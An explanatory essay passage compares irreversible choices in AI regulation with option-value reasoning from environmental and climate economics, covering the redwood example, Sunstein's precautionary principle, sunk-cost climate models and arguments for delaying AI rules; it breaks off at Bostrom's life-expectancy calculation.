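# Irreversible choices on both sides of AI development and regulation

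## What it means for a choice to be irreversible on both sides

A choice is irreversible to the extent that undoing it is costly, slow or impossible. Environmental economists and lawyers have worked with the idea for half a century, mostly in relation to deforestation, extinction and climate change. Both sides of the debate over regulating artificial intelligence (AI) now use it to argue for caution. People who want governments to restrict AI warn that hospitals, firms and public offices will come to depend on systems they cannot give up, or that a developer will publish a model that nobody can recall. People who want governments to hold off warn that rules may stay in force after the reasons for them are gone, and that countries that pause AI development for a few years may never catch up.

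Restraint here means any public or private decision to slow, limit or forbid the development or release of an AI system. Whether restraint or its absence closes off more future options is largely a question of fact. But those facts are useful only to someone who knows why a harm's permanence should matter in addition to its size. Economists answered that question in the 1970s, using the example of a forest.

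### Log now, or wait and learn

Arrow and Fisher (1974) asked how uncertainty about environmental costs should change the decision to go ahead with a project in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. In their example, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) retells in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the authorities can keep a virgin redwood forest for recreation or open it to clear-cut logging. Logging is irreversible for all practical purposes, and nobody yet knows what the standing forest is worth. Arrow and Fisher concluded that it is worth paying something to wait for that information.

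*Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), divides the argument into two periods, now and later. An authority that logs a forest now earns a known income in both periods. If it leaves the forest alone, it gets some value now, but the later value is not yet known. That value could be high if, for example, the trees turn out to hold useful genetic information, or low if they do not. In an invented example, logging brings 60 in each period, while the standing forest is worth 30 now and either 150 or 10 later, with even odds.

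Conventional cost-benefit analysis compares two commitments. Logging now is worth 60 + 60 = 120. Preserving the forest for good is worth 30 plus the average of 150 and 10, which makes 110. So the authority logs. But it has another plan open to it, which is to leave the trees for one period, find out what they are worth and then choose. If the answer is 150, it keeps them. If the answer is 10, it logs and takes the later period's 60. That plan is worth 30 + ½ × 150 + ½ × 60 = 135, more than either commitment. The 15 by which it beats logging now is the option value: the extra worth of a choice that keeps later choices open while information is still arriving. (Environmental economists often write "quasi-option value", to avoid confusion with an older concept that depends on people's dislike of risk.)

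Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, put the result in general form. Write θ for whatever the authority does not yet know, B for the later period's benefit, and E for an average over the possible values of θ. Then

$$E\big[\max\{B(\text{stand},\theta),\,B(\text{log},\theta)\}\big]\;\ge\;\max\big\{E[B(\text{stand},\theta)],\;E[B(\text{log},\theta)]\big\}$$

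The left side is the average value when the authority learns θ and then picks the better use, and the right side is the value when it picks a use in advance based on averages. The left side is never smaller, because the authority can always ignore what it learns and do what it would have done anyway. With the figures above, the left side is 105 and the right side is 80, a gap of 25. Permanent preservation is worth 10 less than logging at once, so 15 of the gap remains after making up that loss. Fisher describes the gap as a conditional value of information, because the information is useful only if the authority has left the trees standing. The result holds even if the authority is indifferent to risk.

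The 15 vanishes if any of three conditions fails. The first is uncertainty. If everybody knows that the forest will be worth 80 later, there is nothing to find out, and logging now is better by 120 to 110. The second is learning. If waiting won't reveal the forest's value, delay gains nothing, as the OECD chapter states. The third is that one of the choices cannot be undone. If the authority could later restore the forest fully and at no cost, it should log at once and restore the trees if they prove valuable, a plan worth 60 + ½ × 150 + ½ × 60 = 165.

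Option value can be large or trivial. The OECD chapter cites work by Bulte and colleagues on forests in Costa Rica, where option value mattered much less to the decision than correctly valuing ordinary benefits, such as those the forests bring to other countries. It also cites a survey by Corrigan and colleagues about cleaner water in Clear Lake, Iowa, where the cost of giving up a year's learning was more than 75% of what people would pay on average, though the sample was only 158. Option value is the gain from deciding in steps instead of all at once, not a separate benefit to add to those from timber and tourism, so someone who already decides in steps doesn't need to calculate it.

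### Degrees of irreversibility

An easy objection, which Sunstein himself raises, is that no decision can be fully undone. A couple who spend July in Greece can never spend that July anywhere else. If a government builds a road in May, that land can't be used for anything else that May, even if the government later removes the road. Any act is irreversible if described narrowly enough, and a word that applies to every act doesn't help us choose between them.

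Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, had already proposed judging a decision's irreversibility by how far anyone can repair its consequences. A manufacturer who makes too many goods this month can make fewer next month, and the mistake costs little, but one who builds too large a factory is stuck with it for years. Their best example is Yellowstone, where the geysers could either stay a park or supply steam for power stations. The legislature could repeal the park's protection if the country ever badly needed the energy, but once engineers had drained the underground pressure, no later decision would bring back Old Faithful.

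Irreversibility is a matter of degree. It depends on what it takes to undo a choice, how long that takes, and how much of the original comes back. Fisher and Krutilla discuss the last of these at length, because a replanted forest may satisfy campers but still lack the animals that once lived there.

The invented forest shows why the degree of irreversibility matters. Suppose restoring the trees costs *c*. Logging now and restoring if necessary is then worth 165 − *c*/2, while waiting is worth 135, so waiting is better only when *c* is above 60. If *c* is above 90, the authority would not restore the forest even if it proved valuable, so the loss would in practice be permanent, although restoration would still be possible.

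Fisher and Krutilla also distinguish losses by scale. One company's bad investment in equipment is serious for the company but usually negligible for the economy, much as the death of one animal leaves the species intact. Losing the knowledge needed to build the equipment again would be like losing the last breeding pair.

### Sunstein's principle and three senses of the word

Lawyers came to the same subject through environmental treaties. The Rio Declaration of 1992 provides that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) and again in the 2008 essay, Sunstein looked for a more exact idea behind such wording. Under his Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who face an uncertain and irreversible harm should spend money or take some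 other burdensome precaution now to keep the ability to prevent it later. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2017) describes that burden as a premium for freezing the status quo while new information comes in.

What the premium should be depends on what "irreversible" means, and Sunstein finds three things people may have in mind.

An irreversible harm may mean a serious loss that is impossible or extremely difficult to restore. Permanence then matters mostly because it makes the harm worse. Pulling a wisdom tooth is also permanent, but the loss is too minor to call for special precautions. Sunstein thinks that, read this way, a precautionary principle for irreversible harms adds little to a general rule about grave harms.

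People who call a choice irreversible may mean that it involves a sunk cost, which is spending they cannot recover if the decision turns out to be wrong. Economists of investment use the word this way. A bank deposit is reversible, but spending on advertising is not, and the spender also gives up the chance to wait for better information. This sense connects with the redwoods, and Sunstein finds it the most useful for the principle.

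People who call a loss irreversible may also mean that something unique is gone. Someone who mourns an extinct species does not want a sum of equal value, because the species was never interchangeable with money. Sunstein notes that unique things are still not infinitely valuable and that people routinely trade them off. Parents, for example, take some precautions for their children and skip others. He also admits that this sense of irreversibility gives regulators no particular rule.

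American courts have used something like the principle for decades when deciding whether to halt a project before hearing the full case. In *Sierra Club v. Marsh* (1989), Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, considered projects that an agency had started without the environmental study the law required. As Sunstein reports it, Breyer worried that a late study might change nothing, because officials are less willing to tear down a nearly finished project than one they have barely begun. Brooks (2023) proposed that courts weigh the option value of every preliminary ruling, since they can reconsider the matter later.

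### Irreversibilities, in the plural

Sunstein argues that regulation can also have irreversible effects, which complicates an argument that so far seemed to favour precaution. A rule that forces power companies to cut emissions makes them buy equipment, and they cannot get the money back if the danger proves smaller than people feared. Regulation can also replace one lasting hazard with another, as when a country switches from coal to nuclear power to protect the climate. Sunstein concludes, "We are often dealing, then, with irreversibilities, not irreversibility."

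Some courts have faced irreparable harm on both sides of a decision. They used to presume that environmental damage was irreparable and halted projects almost automatically, but they made an exception when halting a project would itself cause irreparable damage. In Sunstein's example, closing a logging road would prevent foresters from removing diseased trees, so the infection would spread through the forest.

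Fisher showed that the forest model is formally equivalent to the standard model of a firm deciding whether to build a factory when the construction cost is sunk and the future price of the product is unknown. The argument for an authority to spare the trees is therefore also an argument for a firm to delay the factory and, by extension, for a government to delay an expensive rule whose benefits are still in doubt. Economists later built models of climate policy that include both irreversible environmental damage and sunk costs.

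Waiting therefore doesn't always keep every option open. In the forest, waiting means leaving the trees alone, which preserves the option of cutting them later. In climate policy, people who say "wait and learn" usually mean that governments should put off regulating while emissions continue. That preserves the option to spend the money later or not at all, but it gives up the option of avoiding those emissions, and the gases stay in the air for a very long time. Sunstein thinks the lasting losses from warming do justify the lasting costs of cutting emissions, but he bases this on the likely size of the losses on each side, and irreversibility alone would not have led him to that conclusion.

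Sunstein adds some further qualifications. Later generations will probably be richer and know more, which is a reason to leave some problems to them. The cost of keeping an option open may fall on those least able to pay it. And flexibility is not always worth having, since people sometimes bind themselves on purpose, as a country does when it adopts a constitution. He calls the benefit of doing so precommitment value. It complicates any complaint that a law is hard to repeal, because the legislators may have intended that.

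### The AI version

As in the climate case, AI policy involves losses on both sides that differ in kind. A few terms are needed to describe them. Entrenchment is the process by which users, firms, laws or habits come to depend on something, making it hard to remove. A lead is the time a follower needs to match what the leader can do today. A hosted model runs on its developer's servers, so the developer can change or withdraw it. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Oversight capacity is the staff, legal powers, access and information a government needs to judge AI systems and act on that judgement.

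| Choice | What may become hard to undo | What undoing it would take | Who would have to do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrain AI | Entrenched rules | Repealing or rewriting the rule, and unwinding the offices, contracts and habits that grew up around it | The legislature or agency that made the rule, perhaps against the firms and officials who have adapted to it |
| Restrain AI | A lost lead | Rebuilding teams, computing power and know-how while the leader keeps moving | Developers, investors and governments, none of whom control the leader's pace |
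| Let AI proceed | Deployed systems that people depend on | Switching the system off and bringing back the staff, skills and procedures it replaced | The developer of a hosted model, together with every organisation that relies on it |
| Let AI proceed | Released weights | Deleting every copy, including modified ones | Everyone who holds a copy; the developer cannot do it alone |
| Let AI proceed | Lost oversight capacity | Hiring experts again, restoring legal powers and regaining access to information | Legislatures and agencies, with some cooperation from the firms they oversee |

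The Yellowstone comparison seems to settle the matter in favour of restraint, because a legislature can repeal a law but nobody can recall a file from a million hard drives. Opponents of restraint have two replies. The first is that Fisher and Krutilla were speaking of technical obstacles, and a law that faces none may still survive for decades because nobody can assemble the votes to repeal it. The second is that repeal does not undo a law's effects. If a rule has driven researchers abroad or let a rival pull ahead, repealing it does not bring back the researchers or the lost lead, so the better comparison would be with know-how that is lost when the last people who had it are gone.

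The forest model also assumes that the authority learns what the trees are worth simply as time passes, whereas some information about AI may come only from use. If so, holding a system back could leave regulators as ignorant as before, and the condition about learning would fail. Releasing it creates the opposite problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma after the British scholar David Collingridge. A technology is easy to control while its effects are unknown, but by the time they are known it has become hard to control.

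## How climate economists weighed two irreversibilities

Climate economists were studying a decision with lasting losses on both sides well before the AI debate took that shape. One loss comes from carbon dioxide building up in the atmosphere. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Global Warming* (Narain and Fisher, 1999) cites an estimate that 13–18% of all the carbon dioxide people emit will stay there for several thousand years, and that the rest will decay over centuries. The other loss is the sunk cost of abatement (cutting emissions). *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design* (Pommeret and Prieur, 2009) gives the example of a carbon dioxide scrubber, which a coal-burning power company can resell only at a large loss.

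Arrow and Fisher's redwoods example involved only the first sort of loss, and their reasoning, applied to the climate, favours cutting emissions early. In the 1990s several economists added the equipment to the calculation, and most of them favoured waiting. Later work partly reversed that conclusion.

### Two limits on changing course

The usual model has two periods. In the first, a planner decides how much to spend on abatement without knowing how harmful warming will be. The planner then learns the answer and decides again, subject to two limits. Emissions can't go below zero, because nobody in these models can remove gas from the air to make up for past excess emissions. Investment can't go below zero either, because nobody can turn installed equipment back into money.

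An invented example shows how the limits work. The planner cuts emissions by *x* units now and *z* units later. Cutting costs half the square of the amount, so each further unit is dearer than the last. *R* is the total cut at which the harm from warming would disappear, and the planner learns its value only after choosing *x*. Any gap that remains between *R* and the total cut does harm equal to half the square of the gap. The planner wants to make the following sum as small as possible:

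$$\tfrac12 x^2+E\Big[\min_{z}\;\tfrac12 z^2+\tfrac12\,(R-x-z)^2\Big],\qquad \tfrac12 x\;\le\; z\;\le\; e$$

The condition on the right contains the two limits. Half the equipment from the first period survives into the second, where it still costs money and cuts emissions, so *z* can't be less than *x*/2. The planner also can't cut more than *e*, the amount the world would otherwise emit in the second period.

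If neither limit gets in the way, the best later cut is (*R* − *x*)/2, and the best cut now is a third of the average value of *R*. When that average is 18, the planner should cut 6 now. It makes no difference whether *R* is certain to be 18 or has even odds of being 14 or 22, because the planner can adjust freely afterwards. (This neat result depends on costs and harms that rise as squares. With other shapes, the prospect of learning can shift today's choice even if neither limit matters.)

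In every row of the table below, the average of *R* is still 18, and the two values have even odds.

| Possible values of *R* | Later emissions *e* | Limit the planner might hit | Best cut now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 or 22 | 12 | Neither | 6.0 |
| 14 or 22 | 6 | Emissions | 6.6 |
| 10 or 26 | 12 | Equipment | 5.6 |
| 10 or 26 | 9 | Both | 5.8 |
| 10 or 26 | 6 | Both | 6.4 |

In the second row, if *R* turns out to be 22, the planner will want to cut 7.7 units later but find only 6 to cut, so it is worth cutting a little more now. In the third row, if *R* turns out to be 10, the planner will want to cut 2.2 units later but have equipment that cuts 2.8, so it is worth buying less at the start. The last two rows differ only in how much gas there is to cut later. Either limit might bind in each of them, but the best cut is below 6 in one and above 6 in the other.

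In *Option Values and the Timing of Climate Policy*, a working paper from the Norwegian climate research centre CICERO, Bretteville and Aaheim (2003) derived the general rule from a model of this kind. The limit on emissions gives early action an option value if and only if there is some chance of hitting that limit. Likewise, the limit on equipment gives waiting an option value if and only if there is some chance of hitting it. Even a permanent loss can therefore have no bearing on today's decision if no plausible news would make the planner want to reverse it.

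They also distinguished option value from what they call adjustment cost, which people easily confuse with it. Adjustment cost is what a planner loses by guessing wrong, even when neither limit binds, because second-period spending has to make up for spending too much or too little in the first. Early action is better when the option value on the climate side plus the adjustment cost of having done too little exceeds the option value on the investment side plus the adjustment cost of having done too much. Bretteville and Aaheim concluded that the existence of irreversibilities is not enough to recommend either course, and neither is a comparison of the two option values alone.

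Planning for the worst case doesn't settle when to act either. If policies might fail, the worst case is that a government pays for an expensive programme and severe warming happens anyway. A planner who considers only that case has no reason to act early.

Much depends on how long each irreversibility lasts. In Bretteville and Aaheim's model, equipment that never wears out counts double because buying it today cuts emissions in both periods. Wear reduces that factor towards one, and they thought it would be close to one if each period lasted 20 to 25 years. A country that buys too much equipment would therefore see the excess wear out in about a generation, whereas they estimated that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere takes 150 to 200 years to fall by two-thirds. Much the same comparison applies to AI, between how long a mistaken rule would stay in force and how long a mistaken deployment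 would last.

### Why the early studies favoured waiting

The environmental economist Charles Kolstad did much of the early work. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, describes a three-period model that Kolstad published in 1992, in which pollution is permanent and the planner learns about its harm between the first and second periods. When abatement involved no sunk cost, faster learning lowered initial emissions, as Arrow and Fisher would have expected. When the cost was at least partly sunk, faster learning could either raise or lower them.

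Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, then weighed the two effects against each other. A society that expects to learn may want to emit less today, to avoid environmental damage it can't repair, or to invest less today, to avoid buying pollution-control equipment it turns out not to need. Which effect is stronger depends on how fast the pollutant decays, how fast the equipment wears out and how much damage people expect.

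So far the theory was neutral. The case for waiting came largely from a simulation Kolstad published the same year, which used DICE, William Nordhaus's widely used model of the economy and the climate. Kolstad found that sunk equipment had a significant effect on the best policy and that irreversible emissions had none. *Reflections on Irreversibility* (Fisher 2000), a conference lecture by the same Fisher as in the redwood example, explained why. With Kolstad's numbers, a bit more investment later made up for investing too little early on. The planner never wanted emissions below zero in any scenario, so the limit on emissions never bound. The simulation is like the third row of the table, where the equipment limit binds and the emissions limit does not.

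Kolstad's simulation also assumed that equipment lasts forever. According to Bretteville and Aaheim, Kjell Arne Brekke and a co-author named Lystad showed in 2000 that even a small rate of wear reverses his conclusion.

Alistair and David Ulph (1997) left out equipment and asked only whether irreversible emissions justify cutting more now. In their two-period model, the prospect of learning lowers today's emissions if the limit on emissions would constrain even a planner who expected to learn nothing. It might also do so when this condition fails, but in their simulations over many periods, which did not meet the condition, the prospect of learning raised today's emissions. Narain and Fisher (1998), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Catastrophic Global Warming*, report that this result challenges their own expectation that irreversible gases would call for more abatement.

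Pindyck asked when to act, where the others had asked how much to do. In his basic model a government can reduce emissions to zero once, at a sunk cost of *k* per unit, and it may wait as long as it likes before doing so. The harm from each unit of gas, θ, drifts randomly from year to year. The government always knows today's θ but never the future's, so some uncertainty always remains. It should act when θ reaches

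$$\theta^{*}=\frac{\gamma}{\gamma-1}\cdot\frac{k\,(r-\alpha)(r+\delta-\alpha)}{\beta},\qquad \gamma=\frac12-\frac{\alpha}{\sigma^2}+\sqrt{\Big(\frac{\alpha}{\sigma^2}-\frac12\Big)^2+\frac{2r}{\sigma^2}}$$

Here *r* is the discount rate, α the trend in harm, σ its volatility, δ the rate at which the gas decays and β the share of emissions that adds to the stock in the air. The second fraction in θ* is the threshold from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The first is always greater than one because acting gives up the chance to wait. With a discount rate of 4%, no trend and volatility of 20% a year, γ is 2, so the government should wait until the harm is twice the ordinary threshold. If volatility is 40%, the multiple is about 3.7.

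The formula also includes the gas's rate of decay, δ. Slower decay lowers the threshold and brings action forward, but only through the ordinary cost-benefit part. Pindyck recognised that acting early also has what he called a sunk benefit, the lasting damage it avoids. In the basic version, though, harm rises in proportion to the stock of gas, so a tonne emitted today does the same damage whatever anyone emits later, and the government never regrets having used up room for later emissions. Pommeret and Prieur likewise point out that in his published papers on the subject, environmental damage is irreversible but creates no option value. The result also depends on the government having only two choices, waiting or cutting emissions to zero, which rules out starting with a cheap, modest policy. Pindyck relaxed that assumption later in the paper, letting the government choose the size of the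 cut or phase it in.

### Bad news for one side is good news for the other

Ben Bernanke explained in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1983) why uncertainty makes investors wait. His "bad news principle" is that only possible bad news matters in deciding whether to delay an irreversible investment, because an investor who gets good news won't regret having invested.

Suppose a clean-energy programme costs 100 and can't be undone. It brings benefits of 10 in the first period and, with even odds, either 60 or 140 in the second. Starting now is worth 10 + ½ × 60 + ½ × 140 − 100 = 10. A government that waits loses the first 10 but can start the programme only if the later benefit is 140, which is worth ½ × (140 − 100) = 20. Waiting is therefore better by 10. Raising the good outcome from 140 to 500 doesn't change that difference, because starting now is then worth 190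 and waiting is worth 200. But if the bad outcome is 90 instead of 60, starting now is better by 5.

The bad news for a government deciding on the programme is that warming is milder than people feared, while for a government deciding whether to let emissions continue, it is that warming is worse. In the table, the equipment limit binds when *R* is low, and the emissions limit binds when *R* is high. Evidence about either end of the range of possible harm can therefore change the balance between the two limits without changing the average. This made the likelihood of a climate catastrophe important to the argument, but the studies described so far had mostly left it out or treated it as something that emissions could not affect.

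### How Narain and Fisher got two answers

In a 1999 paper, Urvashi Narain and Anthony Fisher model a catastrophe that can strike at any time and permanently reduces human welfare to zero. They first consider a fixed risk, then a risk that grows with the stock of greenhouse gas, which they think is closer to the physical facts. One example is the disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet. Loosely speaking, they found that the accumulation of gas affected the best rate of emissions more than sunk equipment did, a result they called "somewhat at odds with earlier findings."

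In the published paper, *Global Warming, Endogenous Risk, and Irreversibility* (2003), Fisher and Narain reported the opposite ranking. Sunk equipment had a stronger effect on investment than either persistent greenhouse gas or a risk that depends on the gas. Sunk equipment still reduced investment, and the other two still raised it.

The directions of the effects mostly agree, but their sizes differ, partly because the models focus on different things. The 1999 paper looks mainly at the steady state, the position an economy settles into over the long run. The version that followed, *The Optimal Control of a Stock Pollutant with Sunk Capital* (Narain and Fisher, 2000), shows why the equipment matters so little there. In a steady state, investment only replaces what wears out, so nobody wants to sell equipment and being unable to sell it costs nothing. A more persistent gas, however, calls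 for more investment for as long as the economy lasts. Narain and Fisher acknowledged that for greenhouse gases the pressing question is how soon and how strictly to act, and that the steady state may be far in the future.

The 2003 paper is about that nearer question, investment in the first of two periods. Bretteville and Aaheim attribute its result mainly to the fact that the concentration of greenhouse gas barely changes over ten years. Later action can offset most of the climate effect of a decade of inaction, whereas a decade's spending on equipment may be wasted. The equipment effect is large in the short run and fades, while the gas effect starts small and accumulates.

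The definition of "sunk" also matters. Kolstad treated equipment as sunk if it lasts a long time, but Narain and Fisher thought the test should be whether it can be converted to another use, since a durable machine may be easy to resell. In the steady-state model, the effect of sunk equipment disappeared under their definition but not under Kolstad's. Pommeret and Prieur questioned another of Kolstad's assumptions, that past investment puts a ceiling on emissions, because a firm with clean equipment can still emit more by producing more.

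The second is whether anybody can act on what they learn. The main model of the 1999 paper has no such learning, because nothing anyone does after a catastrophe makes any difference. The later paper does include learning, but that can't be the whole explanation for the reversal. The 1998 version of the 1999 paper also had a numerical model in which the planner acted on new information, and there too Narain and Fisher reported a stronger effect from the gas.

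The argument for waiting weakened once economists assumed that emissions affect the risk of catastrophe. Fisher reported in his lecture that if the risk is fixed, investment now in equipment that cuts emissions falls steadily as the money spent on it becomes harder to recover. If the risk grows with the stock of greenhouse gas, investment could rise or fall, because the equipment also makes the catastrophe less likely. Much the same question arises with AI. A regulator who believes that wider deployment makes a disaster more likely has a reason for restraint that would not exist if the risk were fixed.

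### Catastrophe, cheaper technology and sunk coal plants

Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, argued in *Catastrophe* (2004) that modest emission cuts now amount to buying an option to stop or slow warming later at lower cost. The idea resembles Sunstein's premium for keeping a choice open, but Posner put more emphasis on technology. A tax on emissions would push firms to develop cleaner methods, which would make deeper cuts affordable if warming turned out to be severe. The argument can hold even if the limit on emissions never binds, but only if early spending makes later cuts cheaper.

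Other economists revisited the effect of catastrophe, with mixed results. Asbjørn Torvanger (1997) used a three-period model in which the chance of irreversible change depends on emissions, and found that the climate effect dominated. Fisher also criticised the carbon cycle in DICE, which let carbon dioxide fall back to its current level within a few hundred years. Natural scientists had pointed out that the deep ocean absorbs the gas much more slowly, and by one calculation concentrations would still be more than twice the current level after a thousand years. Nordhaus changed the model to reflect this. Fisher noted that such distant effects matter much only to someone who uses a low discount rate.

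Pommeret and Prieur built a model with an unlimited horizon, in which emissions can't be negative and adopting a policy has a sunk cost. They found that when policy is cheap, the best level of pollution is higher than it would be without irreversibility, because the economy can count on adopting the policy later. When policy is expensive, that fallback is worth less, and the best level of pollution is lower. Their calibrated numbers put the economy in the expensive case. They concluded that ignoring irreversibility may lead governments to pollute too much, whereas earlier studies had suggested that it leads them to cut emissions too much.

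Another objection to the case for waiting is that polluters have sunk costs too. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Baldwin, Cai and Kuralbayeva, 2018) cites estimates that put planned investment in coal plants at almost a trillion dollars, and a coal plant is no easier to turn back into money than a scrubber. The paper shows that owners who expect climate policy to make such plants unprofitable should stop building them earlier than they would if they could convert the plants to something else. The existing plants then earn unusually high returns for a while, which make up for the losses to come. Sunk costs therefore bring emissions down sooner, though in the simulations this happened only under strict climate targets. The model includes sunk costs on the polluting side, but it doesn't measure an option value because it has no uncertainty about the future.

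Baldwin and colleagues also included learning by doing, in which a technology gets cheaper as people build more of it. Renewable electricity had become much more competitive by then, mainly because of falling costs. If costs fell with time alone, that would be a reason to wait for cheaper equipment, but if they fall because people build, waiting delays the decline. In this model the best subsidy for clean energy normally rises with how fast the technology is spreading, so earlier deployment strengthens the case for support. They acknowledge that other researchers have found the effect of learning by doing on the timing of emission cuts to be ambiguous.

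They also compared a carbon tax with a subsidy for renewables, for a government that can use only one of them. The tax reduced welfare less than the subsidy under ambitious targets, but more under mild ones. A government unsure how strict it will eventually have to be might see that as a reason to start with the subsidy.

Recent work hasn't settled which irreversibility is generally larger. Pindyck (2020), in *What We Know and Don't Know about Climate Change*, still held that even if we could predict how much the planet will warm, we could say very little about the impact. Bauer, Proistosescu and Wagner (2023), in *Carbon Dioxide as a Risky Asset*, started from the uncertainty and priced carbon with methods from finance. They found economic support for the targets in the 2015 Paris Agreement, under which governments aim to keep warming well below 2°C. Their conclusion differs sharply from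 the advice to wait that economists drew from the simulations of the 1990s. They reached it by modelling the risks of warming explicitly, without claiming that damage to the climate must always outweigh money sunk in preventing it.

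## The case for waiting before regulating AI

The economists who advised waiting on climate policy were concerned about irreversible spending on clean equipment. People who want governments to delay regulating AI worry instead that rules will become entrenched, that a lead in AI will be lost, and that people will die waiting for benefits AI could have brought sooner.

### A regulator's option to wait

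The worry that government isn't keeping up with AI is known as the pacing problem. In *The Value of Waiting*, Will Rinehart (2025) of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that a widening gap between technology and law is often a reason to wait. He borrowed the idea of a real option from finance, where it means a firm's right, but not its obligation, to make an investment later. He argued that regulators hold something similar because they can "act now or hold their authority in reserve" until they know more. Passing a rule today uses up that option, so the rule's benefits also have to make up for the lost option value.

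The case for waiting depends on how hard a rule is to repeal, as an invented example modeled on the redwood one shows. Suppose that, over two periods, a rule brings a net gain of 30 per period if a feared harm is real and a net loss of 20 per period if it isn't. The odds are even, and the legislature will learn which is true after one period. Passing a permanent rule now is worth 2 × (½ × 30 − ½ × 20) = 10. Waiting, and passing the rule only if the harm is real, is worth ½ × 30 = 15. But if the legislature can repeal a mistaken rule at a one-time loss of *c*, acting now is worth 20 − *c*/2 for any *c* up to 20. Waiting is then better only if *c* is more than 10.

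Rinehart writes a good deal about uncertainty and learning but little about why a legislature couldn't simply repeal a bad rule. He admits that the regulator's option burdens companies by leaving them uncertain about what the law will require. He thinks companies want clear rules, but that hurried state laws could leave everyone worse off.

### How a rule becomes hard to repeal

In *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right* (2023), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, describes two defaults that a government can choose between. Under the precautionary principle, officials presume that a new system is harmful until its maker proves it safe. Under what he calls permissionless innovation, they presume that it is safe until somebody proves it harmful. Permissionless innovation still leaves room for regulation. According to *The high price of regulating AI* (2025),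 an op-ed in the Washington Examiner, Thierer thinks experiments should go ahead unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and targeted laws should deal with specific abuses.

In testimony for the House hearing *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership* (2025), Thierer asked whether AI would be "born free" or regulated from the start. He credited American success in computing and the internet to the light regulation of the 1990s, and noted that the digital economy supported 8.9 million jobs in 2022. That history is consistent with his argument but does not prove it, because the United States also had deep capital markets and strong universities.

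AI regulation is hard to reverse partly because firms spend money to comply with it. Rinehart (2025), in *The Best AI Law May Be One That Already Exists*, examined a Texas bill then before the legislature. It would have required developers, and the companies using their systems, to write risk policies and reports, including a separate impact assessment for every use. Rinehart quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who pointed out that firms would have to update these documents after each substantial modification, which for a frontier language model happens almost monthly. Firms would hire people and redesign products to comply, and they would not get that money back if the law were repealed.

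Sunk compliance costs can also turn a firm from an opponent of a rule into a defender of it. Suppose a rule costs a large company 10 to set up and 1 a year to follow, and keeps out small rivals that would otherwise take 2 a year of its profit. Over five years the company would pay 15 to protect 10, so it opposes the bill. Once it has spent the 10 on setup, keeping the rule for another five years costs 5 and still protects 10, so it opposes repeal. Rinehart, less cynically, thinks Meta supported federal rules on children's apps mainly to reduce its own legal risk, and only perhaps to hurt competitors. A firm with that motive also has reason to defend a settled rule.

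Officials and professionals then come to depend on the rule for their jobs. The Texas bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Council with power to issue binding rules on ethical AI, and Rinehart warned that a later agency head could tighten them. Lawyers, auditors and compliance staff would have earned a living from those rules. The people a rule harms most are harder to organise. Thierer asked the committee to imagine an entrepreneur in a dorm room who faces hundreds of conflicting definitions and liability threats. If she gives up, nobody will know what she would have built, and she will have no company to lobby with.

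Rules can also continue to shape products after they are repealed. According to the Washington Examiner op-ed, when states pass different laws, companies either split the market or build the strictest rules into every product. If companies build in the strictest rules, a state that repeals its own law may see little change.

The mechanism is plausible, but these writers mostly reason from pending bills and don't measure how often rules outlast their usefulness. Thierer reports that Colorado Governor Jared Polis wanted to revise a major AI law a year after signing it. That shows lawmakers can reconsider, but it happened before the law's main duties took effect, when firms had invested relatively little in complying.

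Thierer proposes a "learning period" during which Congress would bar states from regulating AI in ways that interfere with interstate commerce. He cites as a model a 1998 law that temporarily banned discriminatory state and local taxes on internet access and online trade. But he also notes that Congress made that ban permanent in 2016. A ban on regulating can therefore become entrenched too, and while it lasts, states can't use the authority that Rinehart wants regulators to hold in reserve.

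### Losing the lead

President Trump's executive order of January 2025 put leadership first, setting out to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance." The R Street Institute quoted the order approvingly that April and urged lawmakers not to impose duplicative rules. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said the country must "make sure that we win the battle against China" and that regulating as Europe or California does "puts us in a position where we're not competitive." Thierer told Congress that Europe had "decimated its digital technology sector with over-regulation." In testimony that September for the hearing *AI at a Crossroads* (2025), he warned of "profound" consequences for security and growth if Congress got its policy wrong.

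None of these statements explains why a lost lead would stay lost. They mostly imply it with the word "race", since a race has a finish line and the loser can't run it again. If AI has no finish line, a country that slows down suffers a delay, which may be damaging but isn't permanent. The argument is strongest if being ahead helps a country move faster, for example because its AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors.

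The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that a developer ahead of its rivals can use some of its lead for extra precautions and still finish first. He likes this sort of pause because it needs no enforcement agency and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. He also thinks it is unclear who leads now, and that any lead amounts to a few months. If a national pause sends AI work to less cooperative states, it may therefore leave the most careful developers with less time for safety.

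### The cost of delay in lives

Delaying a technology also deprives people of its benefits, and some of them will die before it arrives. Sunstein's *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002) illustrates this with new medicines. Strict testing protects patients from bad drugs but keeps good ones from people who need them, which he calls a loss of "opportunity benefits". He concluded that a strong precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. That conclusion weakens a general presumption against regulation as much as one in favor of it. In its discussion of driverless cars, the Washington Examiner's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* calls the victims of excessive caution an "invisible graveyard".

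Bostrom takes this reasoning furthest. About 170,000 people die every day, he notes, so a world without superintelligence (roughly, AI far more capable than people) isn't safe either. He compares building it to risky surgery on a patient whose heart disease will otherwise be fatal. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and superintelligent medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

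$$(1-x)\cdot 1400>40,\qquad\text{that is, when } x<97.1\%$$

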